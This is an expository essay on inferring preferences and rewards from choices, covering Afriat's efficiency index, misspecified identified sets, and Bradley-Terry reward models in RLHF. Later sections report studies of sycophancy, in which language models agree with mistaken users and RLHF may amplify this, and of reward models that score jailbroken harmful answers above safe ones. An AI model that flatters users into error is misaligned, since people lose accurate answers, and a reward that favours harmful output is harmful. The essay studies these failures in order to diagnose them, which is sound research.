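| Shopper | First basket (kilos of rice, beans) | Second basket | Second basket at first prices | First basket at second prices | GARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6, 12 | 12, 6 | $30 | $30 | passes |
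| Ben | 9, 6 | 4, 10 | $18 | $21 | fails |
| Cara | 8, 8 | 4, 10 | $18 | $24 | fails |
| Dev | 7.99, 8.02 | 4, 10 | $18 | $24.03 | passes |

Ana passes because, on each visit, she could not have afforded the basket she bought on the other. Ben could have afforded either basket on both visits, with money to spare, but he chose a different one each time, so no increasing utility function can make both of his choices best.

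Many utility functions fit Ana's purchases. One is the quantity of rice times the quantity of beans. Another is the smaller of $2\,\text{rice} + \text{beans}$ and $\text{rice} + 2\,\text{beans}$, which has the form Afriat's proof uses, the minimum of several linear functions, one for each purchase. The two functions differ in how they rank baskets she never had the chance to buy. For example, a basket with 2 kilos of rice and 30 of beans ranks below her first basket under the first function and above it under the second.

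The *identified set* is the set of everything compatible with the data and the assumptions. For Ana it is a large collection of utility functions, and for Ben it is empty. It can also be a range of numbers, such as the possible values of the police officer's search threshold, which lay between 1 and 50 per cent. In each case the estimand is the whole set, and favouring one member over the others requires a further assumption.

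### How much money the contradictions waste

Most long records contain at least one contradiction, so economists usually measure its size. Afriat's efficiency index shrinks every budget to a share $e$ of what the shopper spent, and counts $q^t$ as preferred to $q$ only if $q$ would have fitted within the smaller budget. The index is the largest share at which the circles disappear:

$$e^* = \sup\{e \in [0,1] : \text{GARP holds when } q^t R\, q \text{ requires } p^t\!\cdot q \le e\, p^t\!\cdot q^t\},$$

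with the same change to $P$. For Ben, the comparison from the first visit survives as long as $24e$ is at least 18, and the one from the second as long as $24e$ is at least 21. The circle needs both, so it breaks once $e$ falls below $21/24$, and his efficiency is 0.875.

If Ben likes the second basket at least as much as the first, he wasted at least 6 dollars on his first visit. If he prefers the first basket, he wasted at least 3 dollars on his second visit. So whatever his utility function is, he could have done as well on one of the visits while spending at least 12.5 per cent less.

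Unlike the efficiency index, a model of noise such as softmax gives each possible mistake a probability, so an analyst can use it to predict the next purchase. The index depends on the worst contradiction in the record, so adding purchases can lower it but never raise it. A softmax shopper has some chance of buying any basket, so over enough visits her efficiency will fall as low as the budgets allow, even if she seldom makes a bad mistake.

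The index also depends on which budgets the shopper faced. If her spending changed but prices never did, her choices could not form a circle, and she would have an efficiency of 1 even if she filled her basket at random. Two people's efficiencies are therefore comparable only if they faced similar budgets and made similar numbers of purchases, much as two clinicians' fitted weights are comparable only if they saw similar patients.

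### What an approximate fit supports

Cara fails GARP, but her efficiency is 1, because any reduction in her budget, however small, breaks the circle. Dev bought 10 grams less rice and 20 grams more beans than she did on the first visit, and he passes. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) uses a pair like this to show that every index of fit either gives a perfect score to some shoppers who fail, like Cara, as well as to those who pass, like Dev, or can jump when the baskets change only slightly.

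Afriat's index has the first defect, and so does Hal Varian's refinement of it, which gives each purchase its own efficiency. The defect is fairly mild, since these indices give a perfect score to a failing record only if an arbitrarily small change in the baskets would make it pass. The second defect affects an index by Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks, which counts how many purchases the analyst must discard before the rest satisfy GARP.

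A more serious problem is that when data fail GARP, there may be no utility function that implies the least waste, and so no best fit for an analyst to report as an estimate. For Cara, every increasing utility function implies some waste, but another always implies less. Chen and colleagues prove that with Varian's measure this happens whenever GARP fails, and with Afriat's in all but rare cases. Researchers who report a best-fitting function have restricted the candidates, typically to a formula with a few parameters. A best fit exists for some narrower classes, such as expected utility with a concave value for money, but the analyst then needs a reason to believe that the agent's utility belongs to the class.

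An approximate fit can still support some comparisons, but these may depend on how the analyst counts mistakes. Chen and colleagues call one basket *robustly preferred* to another if every utility function that fits well enough ranks it at least as high. Under Afriat's measure, Ben robustly prefers his first basket to his second, because the opposite ranking would imply that he wasted 6 dollars rather than 3. Under the Houtman-Maks measure, neither basket is robustly preferred to the other, because discarding either purchase removes the contradiction.

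This dependence amounts to a weak behavioural model. Chen and colleagues show that using Afriat's measure is equivalent to assuming that the shopper overlooked every basket costing more than a share $e$ of her budget, except the one she bought. Anyone who uses the measure to infer that Ben prefers his first basket relies on this assumption or a similar one.

In practice the choice of measure may matter less than it does for Ben. Chen and colleagues studied two years of drinks purchases by 267 American households, of which only 16 satisfied GARP. They asked how much more of other drinks a household would need to make up for a 25 per cent cut in soda. The median lower bound was 10 per cent and the median upper bound was 63 per cent, and all three measures gave similar results. With 40 per cent more of other drinks, about 40 per cent of households would robustly prefer the new bundle and 10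 per cent the old one. For the remaining half, we can't tell from the records which bundle they would prefer. These bounds assume that a household's purchases in a fortnight reflect what it wants to drink in that fortnight, which is doubtful if it stocks up during sales.

### Bets with unknown odds

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg argued that people avoid bets whose odds they don't know, which contradicts the standard theory that they act on a single set of probabilities. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) tested this without assuming a formula for utility or errors. It used an experiment that David Ahn and colleagues published in 2014, in which 154 people each divided a budget among three assets in 50 rounds with varying prices. Each asset paid out in one of three states. The subjects knew that state 2 had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was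 split between states 1 and 3. Another 168 people had done the same task knowing that all three states were equally likely.

Suppose asset 1 is the cheapest and asset 3 the most expensive, and a subject buys most of asset 2. If she acts on a single set of probabilities, she must think state 1 has a probability below one third, or she would have bought more of asset 1. Later the prices of assets 1 and 3 swap, and so do her purchases of them, while she still buys most of asset 2. Now she must think state 3 has a probability below one third. The two beliefs can't both be right, because the probabilities of states 1 and 3 add up to two thirds. Yet she satisfies GARP, because she could not have afforded either allocation when she chose the other.

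Dembo and colleagues therefore computed Afriat's efficiency for a series of increasingly strict requirements. Only 20 subjects satisfied GARP exactly, and none satisfied expected utility exactly. The table shows how many came close to meeting each requirement.

| Requirement on the utility function | Subjects with efficiency above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Respects the known odds and treats states 1 and 3 alike | 68.2% |
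| Respects equal odds for all three states | 44.8% |
| Gives a fixed extra weight to the worse or better of states 1 and 3 | 39.6% |
| Is expected utility with equal odds | 28.6% |

Subjects who didn't know the odds were about as consistent with GARP and with expected utility as those who did. But the gap between the first two rows differed, which leaves more room for theories of ambiguity than the experiment with known odds did. The model in the third row, which Dembo and colleagues call kinked, explained 42.9 per cent of subjects better than the requirement in the second row, and 44.8 per cent worse. A broader class of utility functions always scores at least as high as a narrower one inside it, so flexibility alone accounts for part of each gap between nested classes.

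One subject put nearly equal amounts into assets 1 and 3, which made her payoff almost the same in both unknown states. Her efficiency was 0.943 when only GARP was required, 0.660 for expected utility and 0.852 for the kinked model. A conventional estimate of her attitude to ambiguity would have combined these departures in one parameter. Dembo and colleagues object that such estimates include people's inconsistencies without detecting them.

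The kinked model also shows how a parameter can remain ambiguous after the analyst has found the right utility function. Let $u$ be the value of money, $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ the lower and higher payoffs in the two unknown states, and $x_2$ the payoff in state 2. Suppose a subject's utility is

$$\tfrac12 u(x_{\min}) + \tfrac13 u(x_2) + \tfrac16 u(x_{\max}).$$

One subject may think that any split of the two-thirds probability between the two unknown states is possible, and give the worst split a weight of three quarters and the best a weight of one quarter. Another may think that each unknown state has a probability between one sixth and one half, and consider only the worst case. They make the same choices, although the first is moderately cautious about a wide range of probabilities and the second is extremely cautious about a narrower one.

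### An interval for the clinician

The clinician treats 10, 90 and 90 per cent of patients at severities 0, 1 and 4. Suppose an analyst who wants her weight on side effects, $w$, assumes only that she takes the better action more often than not at each severity. She leaves most patients of severity 0 untreated, so $0 - w$ cannot be positive. She treats most patients of severity 1, so $1 - w$ cannot be negative. Severity 4 adds nothing new. The identified set is

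$$0 \le w \le 1.$$

The interval contains the true value, 0.5, and excludes the regression's estimate of 1.46 at clinic B. It doesn't depend on the mix of patients, as long as some have severity 0 and some have severity 1, so the analyst gets the same interval at clinics A and B.

More records of the same kind will not narrow the interval, but records of patients with other severities could. For example, if the clinician treats most patients of severity 0.7, $w$ is at most 0.7. The interval also lets us compare clinicians. If a colleague leaves most patients of severity 1 untreated, his $w$ is at least 1. He therefore gives side effects at least as much weight as she does, however noisy their choices are, provided the assumption holds for both.

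Any single number inside the interval comes from the noise model. When the data contain only severities 0 and 1, the logistic regression gives 0.50 because the clinician errs equally often at both. Suppose instead that she forgets to treat 30 per cent of patients of severity 1. The regression then gives 0.72, although her values haven't changed and the interval still runs from 0 to 1. The regression uses the error rates to choose a point in the interval, which is justified only if her choices follow the softmax model.

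It may not even be clear what the true value of $w$ would be for a real clinician. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, note that a causal effect remains well defined when the statistical model is wrong, but that it is hard to define a "true value" for a parameter of an assumed utility formula. The interval can avoid this difficulty because the clinician's break-even severity, at which she would be indifferent about treatment, has a meaning whether or not her gain is exactly $x - w$. If her gain from treating rises with severity in any way, the same argument shows that the break-even severity is between 0 and 1.

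### Tight bounds from a wrong assumption

An interval can also be wrong, and a wrong interval may look more informative than a correct one. Suppose the clinic sees patients of severity 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. The clinician's true $w$ is still 0.5, and she treats 10 per cent of patients at severity 0 and 90 per cent at severities 0.7 and 1. Her behaviour at the other two severities varies across the table.

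| Treated at severity 0.4 | Treated at severity 0.6 | Identified set for $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 60% | 40% | empty |

In the second row, she overlooks most patients with severity 0.6, perhaps because their symptoms are easy to miss. The interval is half as wide as in the first row and no longer contains the true value. An analyst who saw only this interval would think the records were unusually informative. In the third row, her mistakes are inconsistent with each other, so the analyst at least learns that the assumption is false.

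*Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (Kaido and Molinari, 2024) studies this problem in models that predict a set of possible outcomes but not which one will occur. In their main example, two firms decide whether to enter a market. When there is room for only one of them, the model doesn't predict which one enters.

In a simplified version, each firm's profit from entering is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, minus a loss if its rival enters too. In ordinary markets the loss is known to be 0.5, so both firms enter a quarter of the time. In other markets the loss is larger by an unknown amount, $a_1$ for one firm and $a_2$ for the other, and both enter with probability $(0.5 - a_1)(0.5 - a_2)$. The data determine this product but not the two amounts separately, so the identified set is a curve of pairs $(a_1, a_2)$.

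Suppose that 1 per cent of the markets in each group carry the wrong label. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both 0.1, both firms enter 16 per cent of the time in the markets with larger losses. In the markets labelled ordinary, they both enter in $0.99 \times 0.25 + 0.01 \times 0.16$, or 24.91 per cent of cases. The model predicts exactly 25 per cent for ordinary markets whatever the values of $a_1$ and $a_2$, so the identified set is empty. The same is true for any smaller share of wrong labels above zero.

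With a finite sample, an analyst may not notice that the model is wrong, because the confidence set can shrink before it disappears. Kaido and Molinari warn that researchers may mistake a small set for a sign of highly informative data. They simulated airline entry and considered a model that was wrong because it omitted an influence on profits. When the model was correct, a standard test wrongly rejected a parameter value in the identified set in 7 per cent of samples. Under two mild degrees of misspecification, the test rejected a value from the set of best-fitting parameters in 16 and 37 per cent of samples. A separate test of whether the model was correct detected the problem in only 0.2 and 7.6 per cent, even though it used information that a real researcher would not have.

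Their remedy extends White's pseudo-true parameter to sets. Each parameter value $\theta$ allows a set of probability distributions $\mathcal{Q}_\theta$, and the *pseudo-true set* contains the values that allow a distribution as close as possible to the true one, $p_0$:

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \min_{q \in \mathcal{Q}_\theta} D_{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, q).$$

This set is the ordinary identified set when the model is correct, and it does not become empty when the model is wrong. In the market example, it remains a curve even under the wrong model. In the same simulations, Kaido and Molinari's proposed test wrongly rejected a value in this set in less than 5 per cent of samples.

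However, the pseudo-true set need not contain the agent's real reward. In the third row of the clinician's table, with equal numbers of patients at each severity, any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 implies that she usually errs at both severities 0.4 and 0.6. Values between 0 and 0.4, or between 0.6 and 0.7, fit better because they imply that she usually errs at only one of them. The pseudo-true set is therefore those two outer ranges, which exclude the true value of 0.5. If the clinic saw more patients of severity 0.4 than of severity 0.6, only the range from 0 to 0.4 would remain, so the set again depends on the mix of patients.

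## What do reward inferences estimate in work on language models?

Developers of language models infer a reward from people's choices between a model's answers and then train the model to earn it, a procedure called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Other researchers treat a trained language model as the agent and infer a reward from what it writes. In both uses, if the model of behaviour is wrong, the estimated reward depends on which cases are in the data.

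### Rewards from pairs of answers

In RLHF, a rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Developers usually assume the *Bradley-Terry model*, which is softmax choice between two options. If answers $y$ and $y'$ have rewards $r(y)$ and $r(y')$, the rater prefers $y$ with probability

$$P_r(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}}.$$

Under this formula, odds multiply, so if raters prefer one answer to a second at odds of 2 to 1, and the second to a third at 3 to 1, they must prefer the first to the third at 6 to 1.

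Real raters need not follow this rule. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that the fitted reward then converges on

$$r^* = \arg\min_r \sum_{\{y,y'\}} m(y,y')\; D_{KL}\big(P(y \succ y')\,\|\,P_r(y \succ y')\big),$$

where $P$ is the raters' true preference and $m(y,y')$ is the share of comparisons that are between $y$ and $y'$. This is the pseudo-true parameter again, with pairs of answers in place of patients. If the reward can take any form, the fit must match each answer's win rate over all the comparisons it appears in, but it can be far off for a particular pair.

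Pukdee and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two sets of preferences that have the same $r^*$, only one of which follows the Bradley-Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted reward was close to $r^*$ in both cases. The average error in the predicted preferences was 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed the model and 6.6 when they did not, and more data would not remove the difference.

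The Bradley-Terry model can also fit perfectly when nobody has expressed a preference. A developer might take "good" answers from a strong language model and "bad" ones from a weak one, drawing the two independently. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model then holds exactly, and an answer's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the good answers to its frequency among the bad ones. An answer that the strong model writes three times as often as the weak one gets a reward of $\log 3 \approx 1.1$.

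### Pooling people who want different things

A company usually pools the choices of many raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Their main example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer American students pay for college. The reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave the grants out, although the information matters far more to the minority who need it.

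They prove that if every pair of answers is equally common in the data, the fitted reward ranks answers by their average win rate against the others, as the voting rule *Borda count* would. The result follows from the condition on win rates, because with equal sampling an answer with a higher reward must also have a higher fitted win rate.

Borda count can disagree with average utility even when most users prefer the answer with the higher average. Suppose 60 per cent of a chatbot's users have low incomes, and each user always picks the answer that is better for them.

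| Answer | Utility, low income (60%) | Utility, high income (40%) | Average utility | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details of the grant | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% | 0 |
| General advice | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% | 0.31 |
| Campus sports | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% | −1.24 |

Details of the grant have the highest average utility and beat each of the other answers 60 per cent of the time. General advice still gets the highest reward, because everyone prefers it to campus sports. If the company never showed the answer about sports, details of the grant would rank first, so adding an answer that hardly anyone wants can reverse the order of the other two.

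A better way of fitting the comparisons would not solve this. If the grant details were worth 1.5 to low-income users instead of 10, every choice would stay the same, but the average utility of the details would fall to 0.9, below that of general advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. Bradley-Terry does recover it in some cases, for example if hidden context only adds noise to the utility of each answer, and the noise is independent with the same well-behaved distribution for every answer.

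Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied a public dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Raters picked the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. The reward model gets no label showing which criterion the raters used. The researchers tested rewards on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward fitted to the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4 per cent of jailbreaks. The figure was 3.7 per cent for a reward fitted to the harmlessness data and 25.1 per cent for one fitted to both.

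Their remedy is to estimate a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the answer explained 89 per cent of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data, 77 per cent for the harmlessness data and 53 per cent for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data is a useful sign of hidden context. In another version, scoring answers by the bottom 1 per cent of the distribution cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, against 68.2 for the standard reward. But the distributions, like the standard reward, come from comparisons alone, so their averages are no more certain to match average utility.

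### A reward that favours the other group

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) ask when raters' preferences lead to a reward that favours sycophancy. They divide the possible answers to a mistaken user into those that agree and those that correct the mistake. They then pair answers from the two groups and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, this average equals the average reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting answers.

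If the model of behaviour is wrong, the two can have opposite signs. In one counterexample, answers $a$ and $b$ agree with the user, and $c$ and $d$ correct the user's mistake. The language model writes $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and each pair for comparison is two independent draws from this distribution.

| Pair | Agreeing answer wins | Log-odds | Share of mixed pairs |
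|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ against $c$ | 35.6% | −0.59 | 62.5% |
| $b$ against $d$ | 98.0% | 3.89 | 20.8% |
| $a$ against $c$ | 41.4% | −0.35 | 12.5% |
| $a$ against $d$ | 12.6% | −1.94 | 4.2% |

The log-odds favour agreement by 0.316 on average, but the fitted reward is on average 0.066 lower for the agreeing answers. Training the model on that reward would therefore make it less sycophantic at first.

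The average log-odds is positive only because the comparison between $b$ and $d$ is so lopsided. Raters choose the agreeing answer in only 48.4 per cent of mixed pairs, so the raw preference that the fitted reward contradicts appears in the average log-odds but not in the share of wins.

The preferences also form a cycle. Raters prefer $b$ to $d$, $d$ to $c$ (94.4 per cent of the time) and $c$ to $b$. As *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out, no single reward can represent cyclic preferences. Reproducing the result for $b$ against $d$ would require a very low reward for $d$, but $d$ easily beats $c$ and $a$. The fitted reward is a compromise that gives $b$ a 58 per cent chance of beating $d$.

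The compromise it makes depends on how often each pair appears. When the two answers drawn are different, 47 per cent of the comparisons are between $b$ and $c$, and $c$ usually wins those. The next table compares the published fit with two others that use the same preferences. The first is a Bradley-Terry fit to data in which every pair is equally common. The second, a target from *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), is the least-squares fit of reward differences to the log-odds, with every pair weighted equally. Only differences within a column are meaningful.

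| Answer | Pairs as sampled | Every pair equally common | Least squares on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (agrees) | −0.27 | −0.49 | −0.58 |
| $b$ (agrees) | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| $c$ (corrects) | 0.15 | −0.22 | −0.47 |
| $d$ (corrects) | −0.28 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Average gap in favour of agreement | −0.07 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

All the gaps in the last row weight the answers by how often the language model writes them. With equal sampling, the ranking changes from $c, b, a, d$ to $b, d, c, a$ and the reward favours agreement, although the raters are the same in every column. A developer who collects new comparisons from an updated model changes the mix of pairs, and so can change the estimand even if nobody's preferences have changed.

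Shapira and colleagues prove that the sign of the gap is guaranteed to be correct if the average log-odds exceed $\varepsilon/[\delta(1-\delta)]$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the average error of the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all true and fitted probabilities on those pairs lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. In the counterexample, $\varepsilon$ is 0.17 and $\delta$ is 0.02, so the log-odds would have to exceed 8.8. The condition is more useful when raters are rarely close to unanimous.

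### Inferring the reward a model was trained on

When the agent is a language model, researchers can train it on a reward of their own choosing and then try to recover that reward, which they can't do with clinicians or mice. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues did this in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) with two small Pythia models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They rewarded the models for text that a classifier labelled non-toxic, then applied IRL to the trained models.

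Their behavioural model is a *maximum-margin* rule, related to Ng and Russell's original method. It assumes that the trained model's outputs receive more reward than the alternatives by some margin, and assigns no probabilities to mistakes. The researchers pair a non-toxic output $o^+$ from the trained model with a toxic output $o^-$ from the model before training. The inferred reward $\hat R$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal representation of a text. If $x = \hat R(o^+) - \hat R(o^-)$, the loss is $-x$ when $x$ is positive and $-2x$ when it is negative, so a gap of a given size counts twice as much when the toxic text ranks higher.

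This loss has no minimum, because once the average loss is negative, doubling the reward doubles every gap and lowers the loss further. Something else must set the reward's scale, such as a limit on the size of the weights, a minimum margin (set to 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger) or when training stops. If the size of the weights is fixed, the method estimates the direction in the network's internal representation that best separates the two sets of text, not how strongly the model avoids toxicity.

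On 500 held-out sentences, half of them toxic, the inferred rewards classified 84.15 per cent correctly for the smaller model and 88.52 per cent for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues note that this is slightly better than the classifier that supplied the true reward. But they aimed to recover the reward used in training, and a faithful copy would reproduce that classifier's mistakes. In a simpler experiment with single adjectives, they compared the inferred and true rewards directly and found only a moderate rank correlation of 0.40.

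They also used the inferred rewards to train the models again. The table gives the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts.

| Model | Before RLHF | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% |

The inferred reward was about as good for training as the true one, though a reward can be good enough for copying behaviour without matching the original. The larger model hardly changed when trained on the true reward, so its behaviour contained little evidence about that reward, yet the reward inferred from it was the better classifier. That accuracy probably owes more to the larger network's representation of text, and to the researchers' sorting of outputs into toxic and non-toxic, than to any goal the model had learned. The behaviour did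 matter somewhat. When the original RLHF had gone badly, the reward inferred from the smaller model was right only half the time, no better than guessing.

Joselowitz and colleagues found that different rewards fit similarly well. They saved the inferred reward after each of 60 rounds of training on the smaller model. Eight of these rewards had similarly high scores on a combined measure of precision and recall, but some gave toxic text large penalties while others gave non-toxic text large bonuses. All 60 rewards came from one model and one set of examples, and differed only in when training stopped. It is therefore hard to accept the researchers' view that these differences are a strength because they might reflect the variety of human preferences.

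### Value trade-offs in polite speech

Without access to the training reward, researchers can still fit a model of behaviour that psychologists developed for people. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, took one from a 2020 study of politeness by Yoon and colleagues. A friend asks what you thought of her cake, which you would give one star out of five. You can choose from eight descriptions, four of them plain and four negated, such as "not amazing". The model assumes a softmax speaker, who chooses description $u$ when the true rating is $s$ with probability

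$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha\big[\omega_{\text{inf}} U_{\text{inf}}(u,s) + \omega_{\text{soc}} U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}} U_{\text{pre}}(u,\phi)\big]\Big).$$

- $U_{\text{inf}}$ is the log-probability that a listener would work out the true rating.
- $U_{\text{soc}}$ is the rating that the listener would infer on average, so it is higher for kinder descriptions.
- $U_{\text{pre}}$ measures how well the description gives the impression that the speaker balances honesty and kindness in proportion $\phi$, where 1 is all honesty and 0 all kindness.

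The weights $\omega$ are shares of the total, and $\alpha$ sets how consistently the speaker chooses the best description. Murthy and colleagues estimated what each phrase means to a language model by asking it, for example, whether a speaker who gave one star thought the cake was "amazing". They then inferred the other parameters from the language model's choices. If the softmax speaker is the wrong model, the estimand is the set of parameters whose predictions are closest to the observed choices for these stories, ratings and eight phrases. Changing the stories, ratings or phrases could change the estimand.

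They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with three levels of reasoning before the answer. Compared with no reasoning, a low level raised $\phi$ by 0.23 and a medium level raised it by 0.21. They interpret these increases as a wish to appear more informative. Each company's models had an average $\alpha$ between 3.5 and 6.2.

On choices not used in the fitting, the fitted parameters gave predictions with a mean squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for parameters drawn at random. The fitted parameters therefore carry some information, but random parameters are an easy benchmark to beat. If the errors are in choice probabilities, 0.03 corresponds to a typical error of about 17 percentage points. A comparison with a different cognitive model, or with a regression without values, would show whether the trade-offs are needed to explain the choices.

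Another check was to give the models a goal. When told to be informative, they had a higher $\omega_{\text{inf}}$ and $\phi$, as expected. When told to make someone feel good, they had a lower $\phi$, but the increase was mainly in $\omega_{\text{pre}}$ rather than in the weight on kindness. In the original study of people, $\omega_{\text{pre}}$ was lowest (0.44) under the same instruction and highest (0.62) when the goal was to be informative. Murthy and colleagues suggest that the language models' pattern is a sign of sycophancy. It could also mean that the human model's labels do not suit language models, and Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the goals in that model might not be the best ones for describing language models.

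Comparing the sizes of the weights across people and models is also risky, because the people used a scale from 0 to 3 hearts and the models used 1 to 5 stars. $U_{\text{soc}}$ is measured in points on the scale, so a speaker who cared equally about the difference between the worst and best cake on both scales would get a lower weight per star than per heart.

### Testing whether the parameter is stable

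A parameter is more than a summary of one set of answers if it also predicts choices after something changes. An analyst could estimate a language model's weights from stories about cakes and poems, then use the same weights to predict its choices in reviews of computer code. Changing the options or incentives would be a harder test. If the analyst removed the phrase "not amazing", the softmax speaker with the old weights would predict an exact probability for each of the seven remaining phrases. A wrong behavioural model could pass the first test and fail this one, as happened with the clinician whose best drug ran out.

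Shapira and colleagues ran a test of this kind on reward models. For each question from a user with a mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then measured the gap between the two groups' average scores. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions. The researchers then had another language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on questions where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. The gap therefore predicted how a stronger incentive would affect answers from a different source. The same reward model scored both sets of answers, so the result shows that its scoring is stable but doesn't show what raters want. Shapira and colleagues add that the gap may partly reflect the encouraging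 style of the agreeing answers.

Language models, unlike people, can be trained on chosen preferences to test whether the inferred weights change as expected. Murthy and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, on two preference datasets with two training methods, and fitted the politeness model at intervals during training. As expected, $\omega_{\text{inf}}$ was higher after training on UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, and $\omega_{\text{soc}}$ was higher after training on Anthropic's data. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model affected them more than the choice of dataset, so they evidently reflect some lasting difference between Qwen and Llama.

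But neither dataset comes with a known weight on honesty or kindness, so the experiment can confirm only the direction of a difference. To test the size, researchers could train copies of one model on rewards with different weights on honesty, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and see whether the inferred weights match. They would also have to check that the training worked, because a model may not learn to do what its reward favours, as Joselowitz and colleagues' failed runs show. In that case, an accurate inference from the model's behaviour should differ from the training reward.
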